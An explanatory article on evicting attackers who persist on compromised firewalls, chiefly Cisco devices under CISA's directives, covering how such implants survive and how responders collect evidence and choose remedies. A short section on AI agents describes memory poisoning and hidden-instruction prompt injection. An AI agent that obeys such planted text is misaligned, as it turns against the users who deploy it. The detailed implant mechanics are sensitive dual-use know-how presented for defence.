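# Remediating compromised devices and AI agents after an attacker has persisted

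## What persistence is, and why removing the malware may not end the access

Persistence is any means by which an attacker keeps access to a system after a restart, a repair or a change of credentials. The trade news site CyberScoop reported that when a United States federal agency applied Cisco's September 2025 patches to a firewall that attackers had already broken into, the attackers' malware stayed on the device. They used it to return in March 2026 without having to exploit the patched holes again.

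An implant is code that an attacker has placed on a system to keep or use access. Re-entry is renewed access by the same attacker after a remediation. The defender's aim is eviction, the coordinated removal of all of an attacker's access to a system or network. Deleting the malware is one part of eviction. The defender also needs a known-good state to rebuild from, which is a copy of software, configuration or data that the attacker demonstrably could not have altered. A backup's age alone does not make it known-good, because the attacker may have arrived before it was made.

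### The layers of a device

A firewall or a home router is a small computer, and its software starts in stages when the power comes on. Firmware, the lowest-level code, is stored in chips on the circuit board and initializes the hardware. It then starts the boot loader, a short program that finds the operating system in storage and starts it. The operating system runs the device and opens the file system, which holds settings, start-up scripts and the programs that do the work users see. Running code is held in memory (RAM), which loses its contents when the power goes off.

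Each stage of the boot process starts the next and can alter it. An implant in the boot loader can therefore reinstall malware that a defender has just removed from the operating system, and a check that runs inside the operating system may miss the implant. So every check has to start from a root of trust, which is a small part of the device, usually in hardware or read-only memory. All the other checks depend on this part being correct.

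Common repairs differ in how much of the device they affect. In a graceful reboot, the device signals running programs to stop, and they can act before they shut down. A cold restart follows a power cut, so programs have no chance to act first. A patch replaces some of the manufacturer's files with corrected ones. A factory reset restores the original settings and, on some devices, system files as well. The table shows the usual case, but individual models vary.

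| Layer | A reboot | A patch | A factory reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | clears it, though in a graceful reboot a program can first save itself elsewhere | clears it only through the restart that usually follows | clears it through the restart |
| File system | leaves stored files as they are | replaces the manufacturer's files, keeps settings and often keeps added files | erases settings; how much else depends on the model |
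| Operating system | loads it again from storage, altered or not | replaces it in part or whole | restores it on some devices, leaves it on others |
| Boot loader | runs it again unchanged | seldom reaches it | seldom reaches it |
| Firmware | runs it again unchanged | reaches it only if the manufacturer includes a firmware update | leaves it |

(The table uses "firmware" in a narrower sense than manufacturers who apply the word to the complete software image of a small device.) Reimaging a device means erasing its software and reinstalling it from a known-good copy. This goes further than any of the three, but even a reimage may not reach what is listed in the bottom two rows.

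Attackers have reached the layers in those rows. *ED 25-03*, an emergency directive issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on 25 September 2025, describes a campaign against Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliances (ASA), a line of firewalls. The attacker altered the devices' read-only memory to persist through reboots and system upgrades. Despite its name, manufacturers commonly build this memory from rewritable chips. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a bootkit, an implant that loads during start-up, on ASA models without secure boot, which makes each start-up stage check the next stage's signature before running it. Cisco's Firepower models have secure boot, and CISA says it would detect the altered memory. The implant in the opening case was higher up, in the base operating system beneath the firewall software, and Cisco states that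 it survived the upgrade to the fixed releases.

### Why small devices were long an exception

For years the usual advice for an infected camera or home router was to switch it off and on again, and it was mostly sound. *Persistence in Linux-Based IoT Malware*, by Brierley, Pont and colleagues (about 2020), explains why. Most malware for the Internet of Things (IoT, small connected devices) ran from temporary file systems in memory and was erased when the device lost power. To survive a restart, it had to write to permanent storage, which was difficult for two reasons. Manufacturers often made stored data read-only, sometimes just to guard against their own programming errors. Devices also differ so much in hardware, file system and update mechanism that a method that works on one model seldom works on another. A survey of 10,548 Linux malware samples, cited in the paper, found persistence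 methods in 1,644 of them, and many of those methods would fail on a device with read-only storage.

Brierley and colleagues then tried to persist on four products with publicly known holes: a router, a camera, a desk phone and a wireless presentation unit. Working only over the network, they made a change that survived a reboot on all four. The router and the presentation unit had read-only main file systems, which required extra steps but did not stop them. Four devices picked for being vulnerable cannot show how common the weakness is, but they do suggest that the obstacle was mainly labour, since the researchers had to study each model by hand, which was slow.

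That kind of work deters a criminal who wants hundreds of thousands of assorted cheap devices. It deters an espionage group much less, because the group may need only one widely used model of firewall. A small device can also be useful to an attacker without holding a persistent implant. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, describes at least three platforms for running botnets (networks of hijacked devices under one operator) made up partly of IoT devices. QTFY uses these botnets to hide where its attacks come from.

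Brierley and colleagues warn that if malware persists on such a device and also blocks updates and factory resets, removing it may require specialist equipment or access to a programming interface inside the case. They expect some owners to throw the device away and others to knowingly leave it infected.

### Four routes of re-entry

An attacker who has lost a foothold can return by four routes, and each of them calls for a different repair.

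In the opening case, the attackers got back in through code that had survived. According to CISA (2026), the implant, called FIRESTARTER, survives firmware patches and reboots and lets its operators return without exploiting the original vulnerabilities again. The attackers used it to reinstall a second tool, Line Viper, so one remaining implant was enough to restore what the patch had removed.

An attacker who still has a working credential can return without any malware on the device. The Record's *CISA*, a news report on the same breach, states that Line Viper gave the attackers access to everything on the firewall, including administrators' credentials, certificates and private keys. They also used inactive accounts that still existed at the agency. A stolen password will still work after a complete reinstallation if the defenders restore the old configuration. Cisco therefore advises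 owners of a compromised firewall to treat its entire configuration as untrusted and to replace all certificates and keys with newly generated ones.

If the vulnerability that let the attacker in is still unpatched, the attacker can repeat the original break-in even after defenders delete every implant and change every password. Defenders may also wrongly think they have patched it. CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025) mentions multiple organisations that believed they had installed the necessary updates on their firewalls but had not reached the lowest version that contains the fix.

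The remaining route is reinfection from another connected system, whether nearby or distant. Mirai, a family of IoT malware, made each infected device scan the internet for further victims. Restarting a device removed the malware, but Brierley and colleagues note that other infected devices could find the same device again, possibly within minutes. Mirai also relied on a weakness that the restart had not fixed, so this example combines two routes. A system with legitimate authority over a device can reinfect it even if the device has no such weakness. For example, a compromised management server that sends configurations to a set of firewalls can put an implant back on a fully patched firewall through the ordinary management channel.

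An eviction succeeds only if it closes all four routes, because an attacker with one route left can often reopen the others. With a working administrator password, the attacker can install a new implant, and a new implant can capture the passwords that the defenders have just changed. Timing matters for the same reason. If a team removes the implants this week and replaces the credentials next week, the attacker has a week to use the old credentials to install new implants.

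### The arithmetic of incomplete removal

Suppose that an attacker has ten footholds in a network, in any mixture of implants, stolen accounts and altered settings, and that the defenders find each of them independently with probability 0.95. The probability that they find all ten is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.599,

or about 60 per cent. On average they have found nine and a half footholds out of ten, which would look like thorough work in a progress report, and yet in about 40 per cent of cases the attacker still has a way in. With fourteen footholds the chance of finding them all falls below one half. To raise it to 90 per cent for ten, the defenders would have to find each foothold with a probability of about 0.99.

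If defenders have a 0.95 chance of finding each of ten footholds, their chance of finding all ten is between 50 and 95 per cent, depending on how the discoveries are related. Treating the discoveries as independent is a simplification that can make the estimate too high or too low. If the footholds are copies of one implant and the defenders look for them with one scanner, the scanner will tend to find all of them or none. In the extreme case, the defenders have a 95 per cent chance of finding all ten and a 5 per cent chance of finding none, which may lead them to conclude that the network is clean. One discovery also tends to lead to the next, since an address or a file name from the first implant gives the defenders something to look for elsewhere. A careful attacker counters this by using different kinds of foothold, so that the search that exposes one is useless for finding another. In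 the worst case, the misses never coincide, so exactly one foothold escapes in half of all attempts and the chance of finding all ten is 50 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the number of footholds stays at ten, but a real attacker who notices the first removals may add more. The value 0.95 is another assumption, and a generous one for an implant built to avoid detection.

### The standard sequence of incident response

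The standard American guide to handling intrusions is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its second revision, published in 2012, described a cycle of four phases that many practitioners still use as shorthand: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The current third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), arranges the work under the six Functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons feed back into all six at any time, not only at the end. Nelson and colleagues say they made the change because most incidents in 2012 were narrow and over within a day or two,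 whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months.

When an attacker has persisted, the relevant stages of incident response run from analysis to recovery. Responders first estimate how far the incident extends by looking for signs of compromise and persistence on the known targets and other likely ones. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on systems that nobody is watching. Containment then stops the incident from spreading. Eradication removes the means of persistence and the entry points, for which Nelson and colleagues give the examples of deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and dealing with every exploited vulnerability. They add that the organisation should identify all affected hosts and services. Together, these steps address the four routes of re-entry. During recovery, responders restore the systems from backups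 or rebuild them, checking each backup before use and each restored system before it returns to production.

Nelson and colleagues deliberately give little detail on method, because they judged that the details change too often, and differ too much between technologies, to capture in a single static document. They do acknowledge that software repair has a limit, and that it may be necessary to replace the hardware of every compromised system when a highly sophisticated attacker's methods are not fully known.

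### AI agents and the servers behind them

The same vocabulary applies to systems built around language models, which also need some terms of their own. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, credentials and stored state so that it can act, for example by reading a mailbox and answering the messages. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and stores its state. Agent memory consists of the records that an agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. The model often runs elsewhere, on an inference endpoint. This term covers the server that runs the model and answers requests, along with the server's address and software.

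All four routes of re-entry exist for AI agents. An implant can survive in the harness or on the endpoint, which are ordinary software on ordinary computers. A thief can use the agent's keys and tokens to reach mail, files or payment systems without access to the agent itself. An unfixed hole may be a flaw in the endpoint's software, or it may be the model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document it reads, which a restart does not fix. A neighbour can be a second agent that shares the first one's files or memory.

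In an AI agent, saved text can also count as surviving code. An attacker can cause an agent to save a sentence in its memory, and a malware scanner would not normally flag it because it is plain text. When the harness copies that sentence into the prompt of a later session, the model may follow it as an instruction. Starting a new session clears the model's working context, much as a reboot clears a device's RAM, but the saved text returns with the next prompt.

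## Finding the extent of the compromise before changing anything

Patching, rebooting or resetting a compromised device changes the memory, files and settings that show what the attacker did. A team that repairs first may remove the one implant it knows about and destroy the evidence that would have led it to the others.

With FIRESTARTER, the implant from the opening case, most of that evidence is in memory. Fixed Intel's *FIRESTARTER Backdoor* (2026) reproduces a technical analysis in which CISA and the NCSC report that the implant, while running, deletes its stored copy and restores the start-up file it had altered. The two agencies name memory analysis as the main way to detect it. They say that rules for searching logs are ineffective because the implant produces no log events that standard monitoring would pick up. Cutting the power removes this implant, but it also clears the memory.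 A defender who does that first may have a clean firewall but no way to learn whether an attacker had been on it and had copied the administrators' passwords.

### The orders in Emergency Directive 25-03

US federal civilian agencies are legally required to follow CISA's emergency directives. ED 25-03, issued on 25 September 2025, gave them until the end of the next day to submit a core dump from every public-facing ASA hardware firewall. A core dump is a copy of a system's working memory, which the system writes to a file when it crashes. If the analysis detected a compromise, CISA required the agency to disconnect the device from the network immediately to cut off the attacker's remote control, but to leave it powered on to preserve the memory. The agency also had to report the incident and work with CISA on evicting the attacker. Agencies went on to patch ASA hardware only if the analysis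 detected no compromise.

Agencies did not have to take a core dump before patching virtual ASA firewalls or devices running Firepower Threat Defense (FTD), another Cisco firewall system. That exception now looks risky because CISA and the NCSC assess that FIRESTARTER can persist on FTD devices too, although CISA has seen it in use only on a Firepower device running ASA software. CISA found that case by noticing suspicious connections on the agency's firewall months after the agency had patched it.

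CISA revised the directive on 23 April 2026 and again gave agencies about a day to complete the first step. SecurityWeek's *US Federal Agency’s Cisco Firewall Infected With ‘Firestarter’ Backdoor* (2026) lists the devices now in scope as the Firepower 1000, 2100, 4100 and 9300 series and the Secure Firewall 200, 1200, 3100, 4200 and 6100 series.

| Deadline | Required action |
|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | Submit core dumps from public-facing ASA hardware; update devices that show no compromise |
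| 30 September 2025 | Permanently disconnect ASA hardware whose support ends by this date |
| 2 October 2025 | Send CISA a full inventory, with the actions taken and their results |
| 24 April 2026 | Check the newly listed devices through core dumps and apply the updates |
| 29 April 2026 | Cloud providers: finish cutting the power to each device and report |
| 30 April 2026 | Federal agencies: finish cutting the power to each device |

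The order of the April steps matters more than their dates. Help Net Security's *New Cisco firewall malware can only be killed by pulling the plug* (2026) reported that CISA told federal agencies to collect the evidence and consult CISA before they cut power, rebooted, patched or changed configurations. CISA told other American organisations to unplug a device themselves if its core dump showed FIRESTARTER, while the NCSC told British organisations to report first and wait for instructions.

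FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, set the cloud providers' deadline. Its notice requires less evidence than CISA's orders to agencies. Providers "must" check their devices for signs of compromise, patch them and unplug them, but they only "should" collect logs and only "may" submit core dumps. A provider could therefore comply without examining a device's memory, the check most likely to detect this implant.

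### Copying evidence in the order in which it disappears

Investigators first collect the evidence that would be lost soonest. Once they have isolated a device, they copy its memory, then its storage, and then save its logs elsewhere. Sometimes they have to collect evidence before isolating the device, because they do not yet know that it is compromised. Under the September directive, for example, the core dump came first, and its contents determined whether the agency disconnected the firewall.

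CISA's *Supplemental Direction ED 25-03* (2025) explains how to collect evidence from ASA firewalls. It requires staff to follow the steps exactly and in order because the attacker had prepared countermeasures that destroy evidence. One changed the autocomplete function so that pressing the tab key to finish a command would crash the device. CISA said it did not know all of the countermeasures.

Staff first record the firewall's model, serial number and software version. They then read a counter that shows how many times the firewall has checked its own memory, wait at least five minutes, and read it again. The counter should rise by one every 60 seconds, so if it has not moved, the firewall may be compromised. Next they save a diagnostic report, which includes the time since the last restart and details of the last crash, and search the memory for a byte pattern belonging to the known implant.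 Any match means the firewall is compromised. Staff store each result on a separate machine, preferably one isolated from the rest of the network, so that the attacker cannot alter it.

The core dump comes next, and taking it also changes the device. The September procedure begins by powering the firewall off and on again, which CISA says gives the best chance of a correct dump. Staff then force a crash, the firewall writes its memory to its own storage and restarts, and staff copy the file off. Because of the initial power cycle, the dump can capture an implant in the start-up chain, which loads again at each start, but not anything that existed only in memory beforehand. On a Firepower device carrying FIRESTARTER, cutting the power could erase the implant before staff copy it. The April 2026 advice to avoid reboots and power cycles before collection guards against that loss.

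A failed collection may also indicate a compromise, so CISA wants staff to report it if the firewall writes no dump after two attempts, or crashes while they copy the part of memory that holds program code. CISA also recommends computing a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes) of the copied code on the firewall and again after the transfer. Matching hashes show that the file arrived intact, but a compromised firewall could still have supplied a false copy of its memory.

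Copying the storage preserves the configuration, the installed software and any files the attacker left. This is easier on virtual machines, where an administrator can save a snapshot of the whole machine. CISA asked for such snapshots in Emergency Directive 26-03, issued in February 2026 after attackers exploited Cisco's SD-WAN systems, which manage the links between an organisation's sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws* reports that agencies also had to configure the devices to store their logs externally. An attacker who controls a device can delete its logs, but can't delete copies already sent to another server unless they control that server too.

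Investigators can also run tests on saved evidence that did not exist when they collected it. In November 2025 CISA pointed agencies to RayDetect, a scanner that examines ASA core dumps for RayInitiator, the bootkit that the NCSC had described. An agency that had kept its September dumps could scan them, while one that had patched without taking a dump could only examine the patched device.

### Building a timeline and a list of what the attacker could reach

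Investigators start the timeline at the earliest known access, though the attacker may have broken in before then. In the opening case, CISA assesses that the compromise occurred in early September 2025. It has not confirmed the exact date, but knows that the attackers installed FIRESTARTER before 25 September. The earlier estimate is the one to use for the repair, so a configuration backup from mid-September cannot serve as a known-good state.

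Gaps in the logs can help date the tampering. The attackers in the ASA campaign suppressed two routine messages that the firewall produces when users open and close connections to the virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted channel staff use to reach the internal network. CISA treats the absence of these messages as a sign of the malware. Investigators can estimate when the tampering happened from when the messages stopped, but only if they still have older logs for comparison.

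Under the same instructions, investigators first look for compromised accounts, because analysts had found no other way to follow the attackers beyond the firewall. The most reliable sign was "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two places too far apart for the time between the logins. Investigators then trace what each suspect account did. In this campaign, the activity included wide scans of printers and queries to the domain controller, the server that holds an organisation's user accounts and checks their passwords.

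Investigators build the list of affected systems by starting with one compromised system. They record every credential stored or used on it and add every system those credentials could open. They repeat this for each added system until they find no new ones. A system belongs on the list even if no log shows the attacker using it, since the attacker may have deleted the record or be keeping that access for later.

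An intrusion involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for Windows and VMware's virtualisation software, shows how far such a list can extend. CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a joint report with the NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, attributes the malware to Chinese state-sponsored actors and traces their route through one victim's network. On 11 April 2024 they used a web shell, a small program that accepts commands through a website, on a server in the zone between the internet and the internal network. The same day they used a service account (an account for software rather than a person) to reach a domain controller in that zone and copy its account database.

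On 12 April the attackers used a second service account to reach an internal domain controller and copied its database too. From it they obtained the credentials of an outside company that managed systems for the victim. They used those credentials to enter the vCenter server, which controls the organisation's virtual machines, and installed BRICKSTORM there. They also reached two intermediate servers for administrators and stole cryptographic keys from a server that handles sign-ins to other services.

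These seven machines are only part of the scope. Every account in the two stolen databases may be compromised. An intruder who controls vCenter can copy the virtual machines it manages, extract credentials from the copies and create hidden machines, so the scope includes all of those machines and credentials. It also includes the outside company's account and every service that trusts the stolen keys. Searching only for machines with BRICKSTORM on them would have missed most of this.

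### What long access does to the record

Dwell time is how long an attacker has access before the defender detects it. CISA reports that the attackers used BRICKSTORM on this victim from April 2024 to at least 3 September 2025. Counting from 11 April 2024, when the attackers used the web shell on the server, that is 510 days, or nearly 17 months. The dwell time may be longer, because the web shell was already there when they used it. We can't tell from one intrusion what is typical for BRICKSTORM's victims.

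Organisations keep logs for a limited time because storage costs money. An organisation that kept them for 90 days and began its investigation on 3 September 2025 would have had no logs from before 5 June. Even a year of logs would have begun almost five months after the attackers copied the account databases. In both cases, the investigators might have found the backdoor running on vCenter but missed the route that led to it.

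Gaps in the record make later steps of the repair less certain. If investigators do not know how the attacker got in, they cannot show that they have closed off that route. If they do not know when the attacker got in, they cannot choose a backup that certainly predates the compromise. Without login records they cannot tell which accounts the attacker used, and without network records they may never learn what data was taken. Where records are missing, they have to assume the worst, treating every reachable credential as stolen and every backup from the uncertain period as suspect.

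CISA could not answer some of these questions in the BRICKSTORM investigation, even though it had reconstructed events of April 2024 to the day. It could not determine how the attackers first reached the web server, when they planted the web shell, or how they obtained the second service account's credentials. CISA does not attribute these gaps to expired logs, and they may have other causes, such as activity that was never logged.

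### Containing at once or watching first

A defender who finds one foothold can cut it off immediately or leave it alone while searching for the rest. Acting on part of the intrusion warns the attacker, who can then switch to a foothold the defender has not found. CISA told agencies not to block an attacker's internet addresses without consulting it, because the attacker was watching closely for changes and could move quickly to new infrastructure. But while the defender waits, the attacker can keep stealing data or spread further.

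A simple comparison shows what the choice depends on. Let *h* be the harm that the attacker does per day while the defender watches, and *L* the extra cost if the eviction fails. If *t* more days of searching lower the chance of failure by *d*, waiting is worthwhile when

*d* × *L* > *h* × *t*.

In the earlier example of ten independent footholds, if another week of searching raises the chance of finding each one from 0.95 to 0.99, the chance of finding all ten rises from about 60 to about 90 per cent, so *d* is about 0.31. Waiting is worthwhile only if a failed eviction would do more harm than the attacker now does in about 23 days. It may well do more than that if the attacker is a spy who has been in the network for a year and can come back for another. If the attacker is about to encrypt or wipe the organisation's files, *h* is enormous, and the defender should cut off the attacker's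 access at once. In practice nobody knows these numbers precisely, and *h* can jump without warning if the attacker notices the search.

CISA's orders combine the two approaches. Before a compromise is confirmed, agencies collect evidence and make no other changes. Once it is confirmed, they disconnect the device, even though the attacker may well notice. These instructions are compatible because blocking an address reveals the investigation but barely hinders the attacker, whereas disconnecting a firewall removes the attacker's whole foothold and preserves the evidence on the device.

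CISA and its partner agencies chose a different order for SD-WAN systems. HSToday's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* lists the steps as inventorying the systems, collecting snapshots and logs, patching, and then hunting for signs of compromise. CISA said the flaws were so easy to exploit that agencies had to act immediately. Patching before the hunt fixes the flaws sooner, but it may alert an attacker who is already inside. The snapshots limit the damage to the investigation by letting analysts examine the systems as they were before the patch.

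### Removing every foothold together

An intrusion at another federal agency shows why cleaning one machine at a time can fail. According to CISA, attackers broke into a server running GeoServer, software for publishing map data, and on 24 July 2024 used the same flaw to break into a second one. From the first server they moved to a web server and then to a database server. On each machine they uploaded, or tried to upload, web shells and scripts for remote access. If the defenders had cleaned only the first server, the attackers could have returned through any web shell still working on another machine, or through the same flaw on the second GeoServer server.

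Some malware also repairs itself. BRICKSTORM checks whether it is running properly and, if not, reinstalls and restarts itself. A defender who deletes one file or stops one process may therefore leave the malware running and alert the attacker.

The team therefore prepares the eviction while the footholds are still in place. It needs known-good software for every system on the list, new credentials ready to issue, and people who can reach any device that has to be unplugged by hand. It also has to agree on a time to cut the attacker's connections. Ideally it then removes the implants, closes the entry points and revokes the stolen credentials, all while those connections are still cut.

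With its September 2025 directive, CISA pointed agencies to its Eviction Strategies Tool, which helps teams plan an eviction and includes a template for compromised ASA firewalls. Users build a plan from countermeasures for containment and eviction, then adapt it to their own network. The template can supply the actions for a firewall, but the team still has to provide the list of systems and credentials. If the team finds a new foothold during the eviction, it should keep the affected systems isolated while it traces what that foothold could reach. Reconnecting them on schedule could let the attacker back into the rebuilt machines.

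## Choosing between a reboot, a patch, a reinstall and a new device

After listing the compromised systems, a team has to choose a repair for each one. The usual remedies overwrite different parts of a device and can't be neatly ranked from weakest to strongest. On Cisco firewalls, cutting the power removes FIRESTARTER, but the September 2025 patches left it in place. Cisco's patch does remove RayInitiator, a bootkit the NCSC found on older models, which survives a power cut.

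### What each remedy reaches

The table includes reflashing, which means rewriting the chip that holds the boot loader or other firmware. Each row assumes the defender applies only that remedy.

| Remedy | Erases | Leaves | Cost | Implant that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graceful reboot | Memory | All stored files, including any that a program saves as it stops | A few minutes offline, without a visit to the device | One that saves itself when told to stop |
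| Cold restart | Memory, before programs can save anything | Everything already in storage | A visit to the device, a few minutes offline, some risk to the disk | One that already has a stored copy and a way to start it |
| Patch | The manufacturer's files that it replaces | Settings, stolen credentials and often added files | A maintenance window | One in files that the patch does not replace |
| Factory reset | Settings and local accounts; on some models, system files | Boot loader and firmware; often the operating system | Setting up the device again | One in the operating system, where the reset clears only settings |
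| Reimage | Operating system, programs and settings | Boot loader or firmware on a separate chip | Hours offline, a trusted image and a new configuration | One in the boot loader or firmware |
| Reflashing the firmware | The contents of the chip | The disk and any other chips | Specialist skill, sometimes an opened case, and a risk of ruining the device | One on the disk or in another chip |
| Replacement | The whole device, by removing it from service | Stolen credentials and other compromised systems | Purchase, delivery and migration | One in a configuration file that the owner copies across |

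A reboot can remove one implant and leave another in place. ArcaneDoor, an espionage campaign against Cisco ASA firewalls, used two implants in 2024. Line Dancer ran in memory, and the NCSC advised defenders to look for it first because a reboot would remove its traces. Line Runner was a web shell that the attackers installed through a feature for customising the firewall's VPN service, and the NCSC describes that installation as persistent. A defender who rebooted the firewall before searching it could have found Line Runner but missed Line Dancer.

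The factory reset is the hardest row to generalise. On an ASA firewall, the reset described by Cisco (2025) restores the default configuration. If a model does not support the reset command, the administrator erases the saved configuration and reloads the device. This removes accounts and settings that an attacker may have added, but it does not reinstall the operating system. Some attackers also plan for a reset. Austin Larsen, an analyst at the incident response company Mandiant, summarises an investigation of Ivanti VPN gateways in which a Chinese-linked group deployed malware meant to survive factory resets and upgrades. The investigation's title calls these persistence "attempts", so the case is much stronger evidence that the group wanted to survive a reset than that a reset fails.

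### How FIRESTARTER survives an orderly restart

FIRESTARTER runs as a separate program and inserts code into LINA, the process that does most of a Cisco firewall's work. According to Cisco Talos, the company's threat research group, the inserted code reads requests sent to the VPN login service. It passes ordinary requests to the normal software, but if a request contains a marker the attackers chose, it runs the code after the marker. The attackers can therefore load new tools through what looks like a login attempt.

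During normal operation, the implant exists only in memory. It registers to be notified when the operating system signals programs to stop, and it also checks whether the device has entered the state that precedes a reboot. When either happens, it prepares to survive the restart by writing a copy of itself to a file with a log file's name, in a directory that the reboot does not clear. It then adds instructions to the mount list, a file that the firewall reads as it starts and that can also launch programs.

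After the restart, the firewall reads the altered list, moves the saved copy of FIRESTARTER back to its working location and runs it. FIRESTARTER loads itself into memory again, restores the original list from a temporary copy, and deletes that copy and its own file. According to the CISA and NCSC analysis that Fixed Intel reproduces, FIRESTARTER also gives the restored list its old owner and timestamps, so an administrator who checks the file's date will see nothing unusual.

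A graceful reboot doesn't remove this implant, because the request to stop triggers it to save itself. The September 2025 patches didn't remove it either. They closed the two vulnerabilities that the attackers had used to get in, but did nothing specific about FIRESTARTER, and an upgrade normally ends with the same kind of orderly restart. The implant saved itself and ran again after the patched software started, on a firewall that a version check would have shown as up to date.

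Cutting the power works because the implant gets no shutdown signal. Its copy in memory disappears, the mount list on the disk is still the original, and the firewall starts without it. CISA's *04/23/2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), a record of a call with state and local security staff, includes a question about whether to shut the firewall down before unplugging it. CISA answered that staff should unplug it only during normal operation. Shutting it down first gives FIRESTARTER time to save itself, and the implant will return when the power is restored. Staff also have to disconnect every power supply, since many firewalls have two, and wait one minute before reconnecting them. Where two firewalls back each other up, staff can unplug one at a time to keep the network running.

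Eclypsium, a firmware security company, gives the right advice but explains it differently, saying that injected code and changes in memory can survive a soft reboot. Talos and the two agencies instead say that the old code in memory is lost and the saved copy inserts it again after the restart. The difference matters to an investigator because a firewall that was shut down in an orderly way and is still off should have the saved copy and the altered list on its disk, and both are absent while the implant is running.

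The primary reports do not support the claim that FIRESTARTER alters the boot loader. Cisco (2026) places the persistence mechanism in FXOS, the base operating system under the firewall software, and Talos traces it to the mount list. A bootkit would also survive a power cut, and Cisco, Talos and CISA all report that FIRESTARTER does not. Some secondary reports nevertheless say that FIRESTARTER alters the boot loader or survives a factory reset. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), for example, lists "Bootkit" among its techniques. The confusion may come from the code that FIRESTARTER inserts into LINA, which closely resembles the last stage of RayInitiator, a bootkit. CISA's statement that the implant survives "firmware" patches may have added to the confusion, since CISA uses "firmware" there to mean the firewall's complete software.

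The claim that FIRESTARTER survives a factory reset is harder to settle, because the primary reports don't describe a test. It could be true on some devices. Cisco lists reload among the commands that do not clear the implant, so a reset that only erases the configuration and then reloads would probably leave it running. A reset that reinstalls FXOS should remove it. Until someone publishes a test, owners cannot rely on a factory reset to remove FIRESTARTER or treat a failed reset as proof of a deeper infection.

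### From the first break-in to the return

In the one federal case that CISA has described, attackers broke into an agency's firewall in early September 2025. They first installed Line Viper and used it to open VPN sessions that bypassed every login check. They added FIRESTARTER before Cisco published its advisories on 25 September, so the agency later patched a firewall that already had the implant on it. The attackers returned in March 2026.

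For most of that period, few defenders had reason to suspect this. In advice last updated on 5 November, Cisco said it had not observed a successful compromise on any platform with secure boot and had high confidence that upgrading would break the attackers' chain. By then, FIRESTARTER was already on a Firepower device, which has secure boot. The implant seems to have avoided the signature checks by changing a list that the operating system reads later. CISA told callers in April that it could not have detected FIRESTARTER the previous September, so owners who had submitted a core dump that month and received a clean result had to repeat the test if the device had ever been vulnerable.

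Line Viper does most of the spying. The NCSC's *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025) describes it as a loader that runs in LINA's memory and accepts separate modules. The modules let the attackers run commands at the highest privilege level, record what administrators type, and admit their own devices to the VPN. Line Viper can also capture traffic from three protocols that networks use to check logins, and it hides these captures from the command that would list them. If an administrator asks the firewall to verify the code in its memory, Line Viper can return the genuine software's fingerprint.

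A cold restart clears Line Viper from memory along with FIRESTARTER, but the attackers keep any passwords that it has captured.

### Unplugging, reimaging or stopping the process

CISA, Cisco and Talos agree on how FIRESTARTER behaves but recommend different repairs.

| Source | Recommended repair | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Unplug the running device from all power for one minute | Someone at the device | Leaves anything the attackers have stored |
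| Cisco | Reimage with a fixed release; cold restart only as a stopgap | A clean image, a longer outage and a new configuration | Slow across many devices |
| Talos | Reimage; on some FTD devices, force the process to stop and then reload | Remote access to the underlying command line | Works only if the administrator identifies the right process |

CISA's analysis says that unplugging the firewall is the only way to remove the implant's persistence. If taken literally, this contradicts Cisco and Talos, who both say that reimaging removes it. CISA's statement makes more sense as a comparison of ways to restart the firewall. Of these, only cutting the power prevents the implant from saving itself, whereas reimaging erases whatever it has saved.

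CISA is optimising for speed across many devices in many organisations. Unplugging a firewall takes a few minutes and requires no image, no specialist and no judgement about which files to trust. It is quick and simple enough to do without a diagnosis, and FedRAMP made cloud providers do it even on devices with no sign of compromise. Federal agencies still had to collect evidence before unplugging a device.

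Cisco's advice aims to leave the owner with a working device whose software they can trust. It labels the cold restart "not recommended" and warns that pulling the plug can corrupt the disk or a database, so the device may not start properly. It accepts a cold restart only as a temporary measure until the owner can reimage. For the larger 4100 and 9300 series, where the firewall runs as an application on top of FXOS, Cisco links to instructions for a complete reimage of FXOS. Reinstalling only the firewall application could leave the attacker's changes to FXOS in place.

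Talos offers another option for FTD devices that are not in lockdown mode, which restricts access to the underlying command line. The administrator forces the FIRESTARTER process to stop and then reloads the device. FIRESTARTER cannot intercept a forced stop as it could an ordinary request, so it cannot write its copy before the reload. This suits owners whose firewalls are far away, and it avoids the risk to the disk. But the attackers can rename the process, and Cisco has seen a legitimate process with the same name get stuck on ASA devices. The option also does not apply to ASA software, which the known federal case involved.

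Reimaging the device, as Cisco recommends, is the best final repair for a confirmed compromise, because CISA analyzed only one sample of FIRESTARTER and a sophisticated group could have left something else on the disk. A cold restart is a sensible first step after the team has copied the memory and storage, because it stops the known implant before the reimage begins. The risk of corrupting the disk matters less to a team that is about to erase it than to an owner who unplugs a healthy firewall as a precaution and has no spare.

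Cisco has also changed the fixed releases since September. In April 2026 it published new versions that address the persistence mechanism as well as the original vulnerabilities, and it updated the list of fixed versions again on 19 May. An earlier patch may therefore fail against an implant that a later one protects against. On the April call, CISA advised installing the new release and also cutting the power as a precaution.

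### Implants below the operating system

Two of the remedies have the opposite result against RayInitiator. The attackers wrote it into the boot loader of ASA 5500-X firewalls that Cisco released in 2012, before the company added secure boot to the line. Whenever the firewall starts, the altered boot loader changes the kernel, the core of the operating system, as it loads into memory. The changed kernel then alters LINA so that it loads Line Viper when it receives a login request carrying the right marker. RayInitiator restores most of the code it changes along the way.

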